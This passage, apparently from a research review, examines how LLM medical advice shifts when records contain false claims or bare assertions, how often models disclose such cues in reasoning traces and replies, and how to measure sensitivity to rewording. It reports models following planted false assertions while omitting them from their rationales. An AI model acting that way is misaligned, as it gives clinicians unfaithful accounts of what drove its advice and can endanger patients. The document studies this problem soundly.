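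The seven models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o disclosed cues roughly 20% to 30% of the time, while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, reached 84% on some cues. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted cues well but often declined to write out its reasoning, so the team could not score its disclosure. Disclosure also varied widely with the kind of cue, averaging below 10% for the supposed earlier answer and for cues hidden in the structure of the prompt.

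It is not entirely clear what these percentages measure, because the paper's text and formula differ. The text describes the share of changed answers for which the model disclosed the cue. The formula gives the share of all cases in which the answer changed and the model disclosed the cue, so a model that never followed a cue would score zero. Under that formula, QwQ-32B could score 84% only if it followed at least 84% of the cues, yet the paper describes it as better than average at resisting them, so the team probably calculated the rate as the text describes.

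One of the paper's conclusions appears to be backwards. On the MedMCQA questions, which mostly test recall, disclosure and resistance to cues had a correlation of −0.72, so the models most easily swayed tended to disclose the most. Ji and colleagues conclude that these models disclosed the least. The correlation is weak evidence for either view because only six models had disclosure scores.

### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

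A misleading record can contain a false medical claim or simply a wrong conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two on 8,627 questions from MedMisBench, a clinician-reviewed benchmark. Each question comes with a wrong option and a fabricated claim that supports it. They added a matching sentence that names the option without giving a reason. In one example, the fabricated claim is that a segment of the liver drains through the left bile duct system, while a bare assertion reads "The correct answer is D."

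Each model answered every question in five conditions: no cue, false evidence, a false assertion, true evidence, and a true assertion. Each cue was a single sentence after the answer options. The three models were R1-14B, a small open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1; gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI; and GPT-5.4, a commercial model released in March 2026.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
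|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the false option** | | | |
| No cue | 12.0% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| False evidence | 62.8% | 42.6% | 21.5% |
| False assertion | 73.4% | 62.3% | 48.6% |
| **Answered correctly** | | | |
| No cue | 47.4% | 66.4% | 78.1% |
| False evidence | 19.6% | 42.4% | 65.3% |
| False assertion | 13.4% | 29.5% | 44.0% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the fabricated evidence. The difference was about 10 points for R1-14B and 27 points for GPT-5.4, so the strongest model had improved much more at resisting false evidence than false assertions. A plausible reason is that a model with more medical knowledge can recognise a false claim about the liver, but has no evidence to check when told only "The correct answer is D".

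Some of this deference may be reasonable, because a user who writes that sentence after an exam question might well have the answer key. About 7% of the questions also refer to an X-ray or other image that the benchmark does not include, and relying on the cue is reasonable there. When the cue pointed to the correct answer, every model chose that answer more than 88% of the time.

The cue's effect depended heavily on its source. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 71 points more often when the assertion was attributed to a clinical guideline or similar authority, 53 points more often when no source was stated, and only 4 points more often when the sentence began "The patient states that". The other two models also largely discounted assertions attributed to the patient. About a third of the questions used a patient as the source, so the averages in the table understate how strongly the models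 follow authorities.

This result is reassuring about patients who diagnose themselves, but it may not apply to everything a layperson says. Claude Opus 4.6 became much less likely to recommend emergency care for ketoacidosis when relatives played down the symptoms. "The patient states that the correct answer is A" is also an odd sentence for a case description. A relative's remark that the symptoms are nothing to worry about sounds more natural and could pass for evidence about how ill the patient looks.

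### Disclosure in the trace and in the reply

Linzmayer and Elhadad measured disclosure on 1,153 of the questions, all with cues that had no stated source. GPT-4.1 classified each trace and each reply by whether it mentioned the false cue. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 97 of 100 samples.

The two open models mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of their traces, while all three models mentioned it in 7% to 90% of their replies. The gap was largest for gpt-oss-120b, which mentioned the cue in at least 94% of its traces but mentioned a bare assertion in only 7% of its replies. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's trace, so outsiders can't check whether that model has a similar gap.

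These figures cover every question, including those where the model rejected the cue. The replies in which the model chose the false option matter most to a reader, and the paper's other counts can be used to estimate how often those replies disclose the cue.

| Model | All replies, false evidence | All replies, false assertion | Replies that chose the false option, false evidence | Replies that chose the false option, false assertion |
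|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 90% | 27% | about 99% | about 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 7% | about 83% | about 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 13% | about 95% | about 17% |

When GPT-5.4 accepted fabricated evidence, its reply nearly always contained the false claim, so a doctor could spot it. But about five in six replies gave no sign that the model had accepted an assertion with no evidence behind it.

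The 95% may overstate how often replies revealed the source of the false claim. The judge counted a reply as disclosing evidence if it repeated the claim, even if the model presented it as its own medical knowledge. A doctor who read such a reply could check the claim but would not learn that it came from the record.

Replies that did not mention the cue had followed it far more often when it was a bare assertion (61% to 88%) than when it was fabricated evidence (2% to 15%). Linzmayer and Elhadad also asked another model to detect the corrupted decisions, and it did much better when given a capable open model's trace than when given any model's reply.

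GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these medical tests, and its successors may behave differently. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour. But reasoning can match what a model does next without disclosing what influenced it. For example, a model can correctly write that it will recommend a routine appointment and still leave out the referring doctor's opinion that led to the recommendation.

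### Moving a silent trace to a clean prompt

Some traces never mentioned the cue even though the model followed it. To test whether these traces still carried the cue's influence, Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 of them from R1-14B, 20 for each kind of cue. They used only questions on which the cue raised the chance of the false answer by more than 20 percentage points.

They cut each trace after every fourth sentence and placed the text before each cut under the same question without the cue. R1-14B then continued each partial trace 30 times. Since the prompt no longer contained the cue, any extra tendency towards the false answer had to come from the transplanted reasoning.

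The false answer typically reached a probability of 50% when the model was 35% of the way through the trace with fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. False evidence seems to change how the model interprets the case from early on, while an assertion seems to take effect closer to the conclusion.

The late rise after an assertion could also occur because models often settle on an answer near the end of their reasoning, whatever the cause. The experiment had no ordinary traces for comparison. The team also ran the reverse experiment on 40 silent traces in which the model had resisted the cue, placing them under prompts that still contained it. Support for the false answer fell, again earlier with evidence (29% of the way through) than with an assertion (55%). All 80 traces come from one small model, so the timing may differ in larger ones.

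### Whether an omission is unfaithful

These silent traces would count as unfaithful under the cue test because they never mention the cue, even though their text helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a trace may instead be incomplete, because no readable account can cover everything a model computes. An explanation that omits the cue might still correctly report the other factors that mattered. An explanation might also mention a cue that had no effect.

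They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models and general-knowledge questions. At least 80% of the traces that followed a cue did not mention it, but many of those traces passed the filler or forgetting test.

They then asked whether the model would mention the cue if it had more chances. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue:

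faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled answers that followed the cue, c is how many of their explanations mention it, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 20 explanations mention the cue, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@10 is 76%.

In one experiment, the cue was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Faithful@16 came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With two subtler cues, an answer hidden in formatting code and black squares beside the favoured options, these models' scores barely rose with more samples. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with the professor cue as a sign of incomplete reporting. They argue that more samples would not help if the model were truly unfaithful, and that all the cues should show similar growth if it were faithful only at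 random.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because faithful@k can never fall as k grows and will usually rise if even a few explanations mention the cue. A model with a 13% chance of mentioning the professor in each explanation would score about 90% after 16 attempts. A chance close to zero is enough to explain the flat results for the other cues. The judge model's errors can also raise the score, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real by the team's own check, and each of the 16 explanations is another chance for a false report. The team repeated the filler and forgetting tests on traces without any of the cue's words, and the conclusions held, but this does not correct faithful@k.

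The team's mediation analysis is better evidence, since it found that cues influenced answers through reasoning traces that never mentioned them. The answer in the formatting code mostly affected the model's answer directly, while the black squares mostly worked through the reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning instead made the answer in the formatting code less likely.

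The team also used a method called the logit lens to decode the model's intermediate activity into words. Words such as "professor" appeared there even though the written reasoning never contained them, often where the model began a new step or wrote "however". The cue was evidently still active while the model was writing an argument that did not mention it.

Barez and colleagues reply to the objection by granting that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness but saying that any notable amount "remains a dangerous risk". That does not address whether an omission is unfaithful. Their requirement that a faithful rationale be complete is a better answer. A cue that changed the answer was critical to it, so a rationale that leaves the cue out is unfaithful as well as incomplete.

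Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the rest of a rationale can be true even if it omits the cue, and Barez and colleagues agree that a high disclosure rate would not guarantee that rationales are otherwise true. Neither side disputes that when a rationale omits the cue, its reader is missing the fact that decided the answer.

### Relying on advice when the record contains an opinion

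A clinician who asks a model for a second opinion needs to know whether that opinion is independent of the first. If the prompt includes the referring doctor's diagnosis and the model repeats it with new reasons, the second opinion may add little.

Suppose that referring doctors are right about 80% of a certain group of patients, and that GPT-5.4 responds to their opinions as it did to the bare assertions. It chose the asserted option more than 88% of the time when that option was right and 49% when it was wrong, so its agreement would raise the chance that the doctor is right from 80% to just under 90%. Without the assertion, it chose the right option 78% of the time and the wrong option used in the assertion 5%, so its agreement would raise the chance to 98%. Real diagnoses are messier than exam options, but the model's agreement is clearly stronger evidence when it has not seen the doctor's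 opinion.

The rationale does not reliably show whether the model followed an assertion in the record. GPT-5.4 usually left the assertion out when it had followed it, and the reasons it gave instead may be medically sound. If the advice matches an opinion in the record that the reply does not mention, the clinician should not count the match as independent support. The advice could still be right, and the clinician can check its reasons against the patient. If the reply cites a surprising medical fact, the clinician should check the fact itself, because it may be an error from the record.

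Asking the model whether the opinion influenced it is easy but unreliable. In Mehta's experiment, models said they had noticed the hint in 99.4% of cases when asked afterwards. But when Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported one 68% of the time. A better test is to remove the opinion from the prompt and ask for the recommendation again, several times if the case is serious. If the advice changes, the opinion influenced it, even if the first rationale didn't mention it.

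That works for a single line in a referral letter. A wrong diagnosis that staff have copied through years of notes is harder to remove, because traces of it may remain in the list of medicines and the reasons for earlier tests. The clinician would also have to suspect the diagnosis before thinking to remove it.

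## Writing equivalent versions of a case and measuring disagreement

To find out whether wording affects a model's advice, a tester needs equivalent versions of a case, which are hard to write in medicine.

### Why similar sentences can describe different patients

Software often compares two sentences by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists align. Sentences that share a topic and most of their words get a high score. As *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* points out, "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may therefore count as very similar, although they have opposite meanings. The scores may also fail to reflect differences in timing and severity.

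Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used such scores to choose synonyms for medical terms. The method made some acceptable substitutions, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", but it also replaced "auscultation" with "stethoscope". Auscultation means listening to the sounds of the body, so this substitution replaced an examination with an instrument.

A better check is whether each text implies the other. Suppose the original says the man's chest pressure "has lasted 40 minutes and has not eased with rest", and the rewrite says only that it "has lasted 40 minutes". A one-way check that tests only whether the original implies the rewrite would pass it, but a two-way check would reject it because the rewrite omits the part about rest and so does not imply the original.

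Two sentences that imply each other can still differ in what they suggest. "He reports chest pressure" and "he claims to have chest pressure" state nearly the same thing, but the second suggests that the writer doubts him. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) accept that a small change in a clinical text can shift its emphasis, how reliable the patient seems, or which diagnoses are plausible, and they conclude that no method of rewording can guarantee the same meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) partly addresses this problem by having physicians answer both versions and keeping only the cases where their majority verdict stays the same.

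*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard, counting a rewrite as equivalent if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is missing. That works for measuring accuracy on exam questions, but for medical advice it could allow a rewrite that leaves out the man's high blood pressure, since he would need an ambulance anyway. The recommendation should stay the same, but a faithful rationale might have to change.

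### From 2,000 rewrites to 1,761

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* describes an unusually thorough procedure. The team took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, a similar collection. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways. The answer options and their order stayed the same. The rewrites then went through three checks:

1. Three small language models, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compared each rewrite with its original in both directions. A rewrite passed if at least two of the three models gave implication a probability of 0.85 or more both ways, with a low probability of contradiction. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed.
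2. GPT-5.2 and a medical model, MedLLaMA3, looked for any change to the diagnosis, medicines, symptoms, findings or context. They accepted 1,753 and rejected 23.
3. A clinician reviewed all 1,776 without seeing the models' verdicts, then looked again at the 23 that the models had rejected. The clinician restored eight of these, which left 1,761, or 88% of the original 2,000.

Nobody reviewed the 224 rewrites that failed the first check. The software may have rejected some good translations into everyday language because their wording was so different. If so, the final set contains too many mild changes and understates how much wording matters. Unchanged text could have the same effect. The team told GPT-4o-mini to leave a question unchanged if it could not change it safely, and some near-copies may remain even though the team had it retry them up to three times.

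Only one clinician audited the rewrites, so the study also cannot show how often a second clinician would have disagreed. The clinician rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites that reached the audit. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health study, by contrast, a physician rejected eight of 60 vignettes rewritten in patients' words.

### Results for 16 open models

The team calculated three measures for each question. Here p is the original question, V(p) is the set of surviving rewrites, and M is the model's answer. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

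Variation sensitivity = (1/|V(p)|) Σ_p′ **1**[ M(p′) ≠ M(p) ]

Confidence variation = (1/|V(p)|) Σ_p′ | C(p′) − C(p) |

Worst-case instability = max s − min s

C is the probability the model assigns to the option it chooses. The score s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the original and all its rewrites. If two of nine rewrites change the answer, variation sensitivity is 0.22. Worst-case instability is 1 if the model answers at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly, and 0 otherwise.

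The 16 open models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Seven were general models and nine had extra medical training. Depending on the model and question set, rewording changed 7% to 17% of answers and changed confidence by 0.04 to 0.09 on average. On 15% to 37% of questions, a model was right with one wording and wrong with another.

Medical training had mixed effects, as the MedQA results for five of the seven matched pairs show. Each cell gives the general model's result first and its medical counterpart's second.

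| Pair | Correct, original wording | Answers changed by rewording | Questions both right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MedQwen2.5-1.5B | 29%, 29% | 11%, 14% | 15%, 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedQwen2.5-7B | 49%, 52% | 7%, 13% | 18%, 32% |
| Mistral-7B, BioMistral-7B | 38%, 36% | 15%, 14% | 27%, 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedLLaMA3-8B | 66%, 51% | 12%, 16% | 26%, 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 56%, 72% | 12%, 15% | 32%, 37% |

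Six of the seven medical models changed their MedQA answers more often than their general counterparts did, but four of the seven changed their DiagnosisQA answers less often. Only one of the 14 differences was statistically significant (the 7B Qwen pair on MedQA, p = 0.02). The team did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and 14 independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about half the time. So there is no good evidence that medical training makes a model more or less stable, and a buyer cannot infer stability from a "medical" label.

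Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy either. Qwen2.5-3B was 90% confident on average on MedQA but got only 40% of the questions right. Confidence variation compares the probability of whichever option the model chooses in each version, so it can miss a change of answer. It is zero for a model that moves from 70% for heart attack to 70% for muscle strain.

The team compressed the models to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They describe the effect on stability as small, which is true for most of the eight models they checked. For Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, however, rewording changed 3% of answers at full precision and 7% after compression, so a hospital that runs a compressed model should test the compressed version.

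### What the common measures leave out

The simplest measure is the flip rate. For N cases, each with an original x and a second version x′, and a model f:

Flip rate = (1/N) Σ_i **1**[ f(x_i) ≠ f(x_i′) ]

Variation sensitivity is a flip rate averaged over several rewrites. A flip rate treats a change from "ambulance" to "doctor tomorrow" the same as one from "ambulance" to "stay at home", and it doesn't show the direction of the change. As in the deletion tests, it also misses shifts that leave the top answer in place. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes for 99 of 100 patients when asked whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests or a referral. With so few borderline answers, the flip rate could hardly rise above zero.

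Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use the spread of answers over many wordings. They were concerned with failures such as GPT-3.5 classifying a question differently after someone added an article to the definition of a category. They first average the model's answer probabilities over Q wordings, then calculate the entropy of the average, a measure of how spread out it is:

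p̄(y | x) = (1/Q) Σ_q p(y | x, wording q)

Sensitivity(x) = − Σ_y p̄(y | x) ln p̄(y | x) / ln C

Sensitivity is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if its answers are spread evenly over all C possible answers. Computing it does not require knowing the correct answer, which is useful to a hospital with many unlabelled cases.

However, averaging hides whether the spread comes from the wording or from random sampling. Suppose one model always outputs "emergency" under 80% of the wordings and always outputs "see a doctor" under the rest, while another outputs "emergency" 80% of the time under every wording. With two possible answers, both score 0.72, even though only the first is sensitive to wording. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this problem by setting the temperature to zero.

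Their second measure compares two cases, x and x′, that have the same correct answer:

Consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y | p̄(y | x) − p̄(y | x′) |

If a model recommends hospital for every version of a stroke case and waiting for every version of an asthma emergency, its sensitivity is 0 on both cases and its consistency is 0. Rewriting the prompt is then unlikely to help, because the problem is how the model handles asthma. Llama 3 70B showed a milder form of this when sorting scientific papers by field, with a sensitivity of 0.04 but a consistency of only 0.48. A model that wrongly recommended staying home for both emergencies under every wording would have perfect scores on both measures.

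Worst-case accuracy takes correctness into account. It is the share of cases that the model gets right in every version v:

Worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min_v **1**[ f(x_iv) = y_i ]

Worst-case accuracy can reverse a ranking based on instability. In the MedQA table, the weakest general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has the lowest worst-case instability, because a model cannot flip on a question it always gets wrong. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, has the highest. The published figures do not include worst-case accuracy, but they imply that it is between 14% and 29% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and between 35% and 63% for Qwen3-8B-Biomedical. The less stable model therefore gets more questions right under every wording.

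Worst-case accuracy can fall but not rise as the tester adds versions, so scores from five wordings and from fifty are not comparable. It also penalises randomness. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each version, whatever the wording, will get all ten versions right in only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰).

### A model that disagrees with itself

The same problem affects flip rates. Take the model that says "emergency" 80% of the time under every wording and "see a doctor" otherwise. The wording has no effect on it at all. But if a tester runs two versions once each, the answers will differ with probability

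0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

A careless report would call this a flip rate of 32% and blame the wording.

Some studies run each version three times and take the majority answer. The probability that the majority answer is "emergency" is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the majority answers for two versions differ with probability 2 × 0.896 × 0.104, or about 19%. With nine runs per version, this falls to about 4%.

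Comparing only the majority answers can hide a change that affects patients, because a patient usually asks once. If one wording lowers the chance of "emergency" from 95% to 75%, the majority of a large number of runs will be "emergency" for both wordings, but the share of patients who get other advice will rise from one in 20 to one in four.

Published studies also define flip rates differently. *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of automated triage, ran each method ten times on 50 scenarios and counted a scenario as flipped if the urgency level changed in any run. The least consistent method, which let the model search the web, flipped on 13 of the 50. By that definition, the 80% model would flip on 89% of cases (1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰), versus 32% when the tester compares pairs.

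In some tasks, random variation is much larger than the effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variation in how much the models produced, while differences between prompts accounted for only 4%. Romanou and colleagues estimate that changes in the prompt account for about half the variation in most open models' scores, and over a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe the prompt's share as an upper bound.

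### Subtracting same-prompt disagreement

The remedy is to run each wording several times and subtract the disagreement within wordings from the disagreement between them:

Excess disagreement = D(A, B) − ½ [ D(A, A) + D(B, B) ]

D(A, B) is the probability that a run with wording A and a run with wording B give different answers, and D(A, A) is the same probability for two runs with wording A. For the 80% model, D(A, B) − D(A, A) is 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, which is correct.

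Now suppose the tidy version of the chest-pressure message gets "emergency" in 90% of runs and the untidy one in 60%. Two runs with different wordings disagree 42% of the time. Two runs with the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the tidy version and 48% for the untidy one, an average of 33%. The excess disagreement between wordings is therefore 9 percentage points.

The excess makes a large effect look small. With two possible answers, it always equals the square of the difference in probability, here 0.3² = 0.09. A wording that moved the probability by 10 percentage points would produce an excess of only one percentage point. The excess is useful for detecting an effect, but a patient or hospital needs to know the two probabilities, 90% and 60%.

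Estimating those probabilities takes many runs. If both are really 80% and the tester runs each wording 50 times, the estimated difference has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a single case can reveal only large shifts. Detecting smaller ones requires looking for a pattern across many cases.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied the subtraction to 25 language models used to judge other models' text. Each model judged the same item under two instructions that differed only in wording, and judged it again with the instructions unchanged. With the models' disagreement with themselves subtracted, rewording lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points when they judged whether a statement was true, and 18 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Writing equivalent instructions was difficult here too. The team withdrew an earlier version of the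 test because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answer, which inflated every model's disagreement.

Subtraction can also hide instability. On the coherence ratings, Llama 3 8B always agreed with itself when the instruction was the same and 67% of the time after rewording, a loss of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself only 67% of the time when the instruction was the same and 62% after rewording, a loss of 5 points. DeepSeek looks far more stable by the subtracted score because it had less agreement to lose, but it was more likely to change its rating after a rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the score of any model that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. The 80% triage model, which agrees with itself 68% of the time, would fall below that threshold. A tester should report its same-prompt disagreement as a separate fault.

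### Comparing a specific change with an ordinary paraphrase

Repeated runs can show that a change to the prompt had an effect, but not which part of the change caused it. Yang and colleagues compared swapping the patient's gender with paraphrasing one sentence and keeping the gender, in 919 MedQA questions where gender was clinically irrelevant. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap are not clear evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer 7.4% of the time after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

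The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of words changed in paraphrased triage cases from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the edit look harmless.

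They also reanalysed MedPerturb, a collection of reworded clinical cases, using both kinds of comparison. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but only two of those 14 also had effects larger than that of a matched paraphrase. With 100 cases, the study could have missed modest effects. Any paraphrases that accidentally changed the meaning would also have made the edits' effects harder to distinguish from those of paraphrasing. The result is good evidence against reading a raw flip rate as bias, but weak evidence that the models ignore gender. Patients still have reason for concern, because the paraphrases themselves changed the advice.

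### Errors in reading and scoring the answer

The program that reads the model's answers can also create an apparent flip. Suppose the model replies "B" to one version and "the second option" to another. A program that searches for a capital letter will mark the second reply as wrong, although both replies choose the same option.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates that differed in their instructions and in how they asked for the answer. When they took Gemma 2 9B's answer to be the option it gave the highest probability, its accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When they instead let the model write its answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash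 compare it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

Extraction failures can be large enough to matter. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 98% of the smallest EuroLLM model's replies to a set of science questions, while the rate for the next size up was zero. For Llama 3 3B, the failure rate was 8% on the same questions and 47% on a harder general exam. Adding more questions would not solve this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over questions, wordings and repeated runs reduces the random variation from each, but error from the scoring method remains unless the tester also varies the method.

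The human-graded results from Hua and colleagues don't support their further conclusion that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. People graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets, under all 12 templates. Correctness changed with the template on 14% of the school science questions, 20% of another science set and 48% of a set of graduate-level questions. Extraction errors cannot explain these changes, because people read the answers. Sampling is also an unlikely cause, because the models always took the top token.

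Both results can be true because average accuracy stays the same when gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. If one template gets questions 1 to 80 right and another gets questions 11 to 90 right, both score 80 out of 100, but they differ on whether 20 of the questions are answered correctly. Someone ranking models may care only about the average, but a patient cares about the answer in their own case.

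*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* also scored models by the probabilities of the answer options, so the argument applies to it too. Its flips are real changes in those probabilities, and the method involves no random sampling, but the models might have answered differently in a free reply. The artefact that Hua and colleagues found is less likely here because only the case was reworded and the answer format stayed the same.

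In the triage experiments of 2026, answering in prose instead of forced letters made Gemma 3 4B more accurate but Gemma 3 12B less accurate. Scoring alone can't explain the loss, because prose answers graded by a capable judge should then be at least as accurate as forced letters. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* repeated the comparison with the original clinical descriptions in place of patients' wording. The differences had the same direction but were smaller (a gain of 5 points for the 4B model and a loss of 8 for the 12B model) and not statistically significant.

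A judge also has to interpret prose replies, and the judges in the triage replication sometimes disagreed about how urgent a reply's advice was. Hua and colleagues mostly needed judges to decide whether a phrase like "the second option" meant B, which is easier. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which five open models graded answers to patients' questions. The models matched clinicians' labels 98% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but only 70% of the time on how much harm it could do. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, most of all when they rate on a scale, as they do when assigning triage levels.

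A tester can separate the two sources of error by having a clinician read the pairs of replies that received different scores. If both replies tell the man with chest pressure to call an ambulance, the scoring is wrong. If one tells him to wait until Thursday, the advice itself changed, and repeated runs can show whether the wording caused the change.

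## Which changes of wording move recommendations

In tests of medical advice, models often change their recommendations when the tone of a message or clinical note changes, or when a user disagrees with the answer. Plainly stating race or sex affects current models much less than older studies suggested. Rephrasing a question from positive to negative has a small average effect, and there is little good evidence on whether the order of the facts matters.

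### Emotional and hesitant messages

*Sense and Sensitivity* compares models with practising doctors on the same reworded cases. The team took 1,954 cases from four collections: patients' posts on Reddit, synthetic messages from cancer patients, exam questions, and short scenarios in which a new finding appears. GPT-4o rewrote them in up to four ways, which gave 6,232 scenarios including the originals:

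- swapping the patient's gender
- removing every sign of gender
- making the patient sound more emotional, with words such as "really" and "very"
- making the patient sound hesitant, with phrases such as "I think" and "maybe"

Five models answered three yes/no questions about each scenario: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in to see someone, and whether the patient needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. Ten physicians made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each of these scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority view of the original case served as the correct answer for all its versions.

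The table shows accuracy averaged over the three decisions, with changes in percentage points. The emotional rewrites cover only the Reddit posts and cancer messages, so the middle column compares them with the originals from those two collections.

| | Accuracy, original wording | Change with emotional wording | Average change over all rewrites, where the physicians' majority stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
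| Physicians | 90.5% | −5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −16 | −13.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −5 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −13 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −4 | −1.3 |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians at first, but emotional wording lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points, about twice the physicians' loss. Llama lost about as much as the physicians and MedGemma a little less, so not every model is more sensitive to tone than physicians are. But MedGemma is not a safe choice, because it was wrong about a quarter of the time even without emotional wording.

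The last column is the stricter analysis, meant to exclude rewrites that accidentally changed the medicine. GPT-4o's average loss there is modest, but it hides a larger one. When patients sounded hesitant, its accuracy on whether they should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6%. (DeepSeek's −14.2 doesn't match its published results for the three decisions, −0.7, −12.5 and −19.5, which average −10.9. If −0.7 is a misprint for −10.7, the figures agree.)

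In one case, a cancer patient reports a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asks whether it is a side effect of treatment. In the hesitant version, the patient reports "some difficulty swallowing" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted the patient seen and tested either way, but four of the five models stopped recommending both when given the hesitant version.

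Another patient has stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version, but all five models recommended a test when the patient sounded unsure. Unnecessary care was the more typical kind of error. Most models recommended more of it than the physicians did, and rewording often increased it.

### How far to trust the physician comparison

The physicians' +0.8 is largely a result of how the team chose the cases. The team kept a case only if the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions, which makes the physicians look stable. This rule excluded between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the decision. Some of those cases were probably excluded because doctors disagree with each other whatever the wording, since different physicians may have read the two versions and no second group read the originals.

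The physicians also had an advantage on the original cases, because their own votes decided the correct answers. They lost that advantage on the rewrites, so their accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if wording had no effect on them. Results on the Reddit posts suggest that this explains most of their drop. Removing the patient's gender usually changes only a few words, yet it lowered the physicians' accuracy by 4.6 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points for emotional wording. GPT-4o lost 7.1 points when gender was removed and 10.1 with emotional wording. Much of the latter loss may therefore come from rewriting of any kind rather than from the emotion.

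GPT-4o wrote all the rewrites, and real patients may express worry differently. "Some difficulty swallowing" is arguably milder than "difficulty swallowing". The yes/no questions don't measure urgency. "Come in" covers both a clinic appointment and the emergency department, so a model could switch the man with chest pressure from one to the other without changing its answer. The models are one or two generations old.

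### The tone of a doctor's notes

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on stigmatizing language in medical notes. Clinical experts wrote neutral cases of sickle cell disease, cirrhosis, fibromyalgia and knee pain in a patient with obesity. The team then replaced up to 21 neutral phrases with ones that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. For example, the neutral note says a patient "still has 10/10 pain", while the stigmatizing version says he "is insisting" his pain is still a 10.

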